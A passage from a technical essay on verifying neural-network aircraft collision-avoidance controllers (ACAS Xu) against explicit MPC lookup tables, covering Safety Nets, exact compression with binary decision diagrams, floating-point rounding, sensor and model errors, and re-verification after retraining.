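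The analysis assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight. A proof of safety under these favourable assumptions would have been weak evidence about the real world, but a collision is strong evidence because real intruders can also fly straight. The result shows that collisions can still occur despite good simulation results and years of verified properties. It applies to networks trained for an early prototype, so it does not show that the current tables or any product are unsafe.

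Closed-loop proofs are possible for some versions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites earlier work that proved collision avoidance for two sets of open-source networks, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. It also develops a "Safety Net", which keeps the table as the reference. The method divides the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines, and a verification tool checks whether every advisory the network could give in each box is consistent with the table. Where the check fails, the system uses stored table entries instead. In an earlier version for horizontal manoeuvres, the network took up most of the memory, so the stored part of the table was fairly small.

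The network may not be necessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* presents an exact alternative. A binary decision diagram tests the bits of the input and stores identical branches only once. If the order of the tests is fixed, two tables that compute the same function always give the same diagram, so it is easy to confirm that nothing has changed. Checking whether two ReLU networks with several hidden layers compute the same function, by contrast, is coNP-complete. A program can also use the diagrams to check properties of the whole table and produce an exact counterexample when a property fails.

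Exact compression and Safety Nets both show agreement with the table, but not that the table avoids every collision. Its designers minimised the expected cost under a probabilistic model, so even a perfect copy may give an advisory that leads to a collision in an unlikely encounter.

### The gaps between a proof and a product

Most proofs use exact real numbers, but devices round. Consider this controller for the scalar system:

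u = −0.8 × (ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000)

In exact arithmetic, the network outputs −0.8x near the target and stabilises the system. But its weights are so large that 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so adding an x between −4 and 4 changes nothing. The device outputs zero and the state grows by 20% per step. Training is unlikely to produce such extreme weights, but a verifier that ignores rounding would approve them. Rounding affects explicit MPC too, but less severely. Each action is one short sum, so an engineer can bound its rounding error by hand, while in a network, rounding errors carry from one layer to the next.

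Errors in the model of the controlled system affect a table and a network equally. Bak and Tran, for example, assume that aircraft respond instantly. If two aircraft approach head-on at 200 metres per second each, and one takes three seconds to start turning, the distance between them shrinks by 1.2 kilometres before the turn begins. At a turn rate of 3 degrees per second, the delayed aircraft is also 9 degrees behind the heading the proof predicted.

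The same is true of errors in the estimated state. At a distance of 10 kilometres, an error of one degree in the direction of the other aircraft moves its estimated position sideways by 175 metres. The usual horizontal threshold for a near mid-air collision is about 150 metres, so the controller may be unable to distinguish a safe pass from a collision course. As with a safety filter, the proof must include a bound on the sensor error.

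Incomplete requirements are another shared weakness. The always-left network meets the third ACAS Xu property because nobody wrote down that it should also avoid pointless turns. An MPC designer can make the same mistake. The cart's controller in the first section changes its force from −1 to −0.48 in one step. If the real motor can change its force by only 0.3 per step, the table is optimal for a problem that leaves out that limit. The omission is easier to find in MPC, though, because an assessor can read a short list of limits and notice that one is missing.

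The verifier can be wrong too. RPM returned wrong results for both Lyapunov functions in the enumeration benchmark, and some early algorithms for explicit MPC missed regions. The two errors have different consequences because the MPC stability proof is a short argument that people can check once for all controllers of the type. The software only has to build the table correctly, and tests against an independent solver have a good chance of finding a wrong row. For a network without an MPC law behind it, the proof depends entirely on the program's answer.

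The last gap is that training the controller on new data, or for a few more rounds, changes its weights, and a proof about the old weights does not apply to the new function. EASA's conference paper warns that learned systems may be sensitive to model updates. An engineer can repeat the check on the updated controller, but it may fail.

A proof about one network can sometimes carry over to another. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network* replaces each of 27 ACAS Xu networks with a much smaller one of two layers of ten neurons, and bounds the difference between their outputs. If the small network satisfies the third property with enough margin, the original satisfies it too. This proved the property for 18 of the original networks. The other nine small networks failed the check, so the method did not show whether their originals satisfy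 the property. The same method could extend a proof to a retrained network if retraining changes the outputs little and the old proof has enough margin.

Explicit MPC is much easier to re-verify after a design change. If an engineer changes a cost weight, the table changes and all the row tests have to run again. But the stability proof holds for every cost and model that meet its three conditions on the terminal set, so for stability the engineer only has to check those conditions for the new design. This matters in practice because tuning continues late into a project. Stewart (2014) describes the development of engine controls as repeated cycles of design, calibration and drive tests that typically take a few years from the first requirements to the engine's certification.
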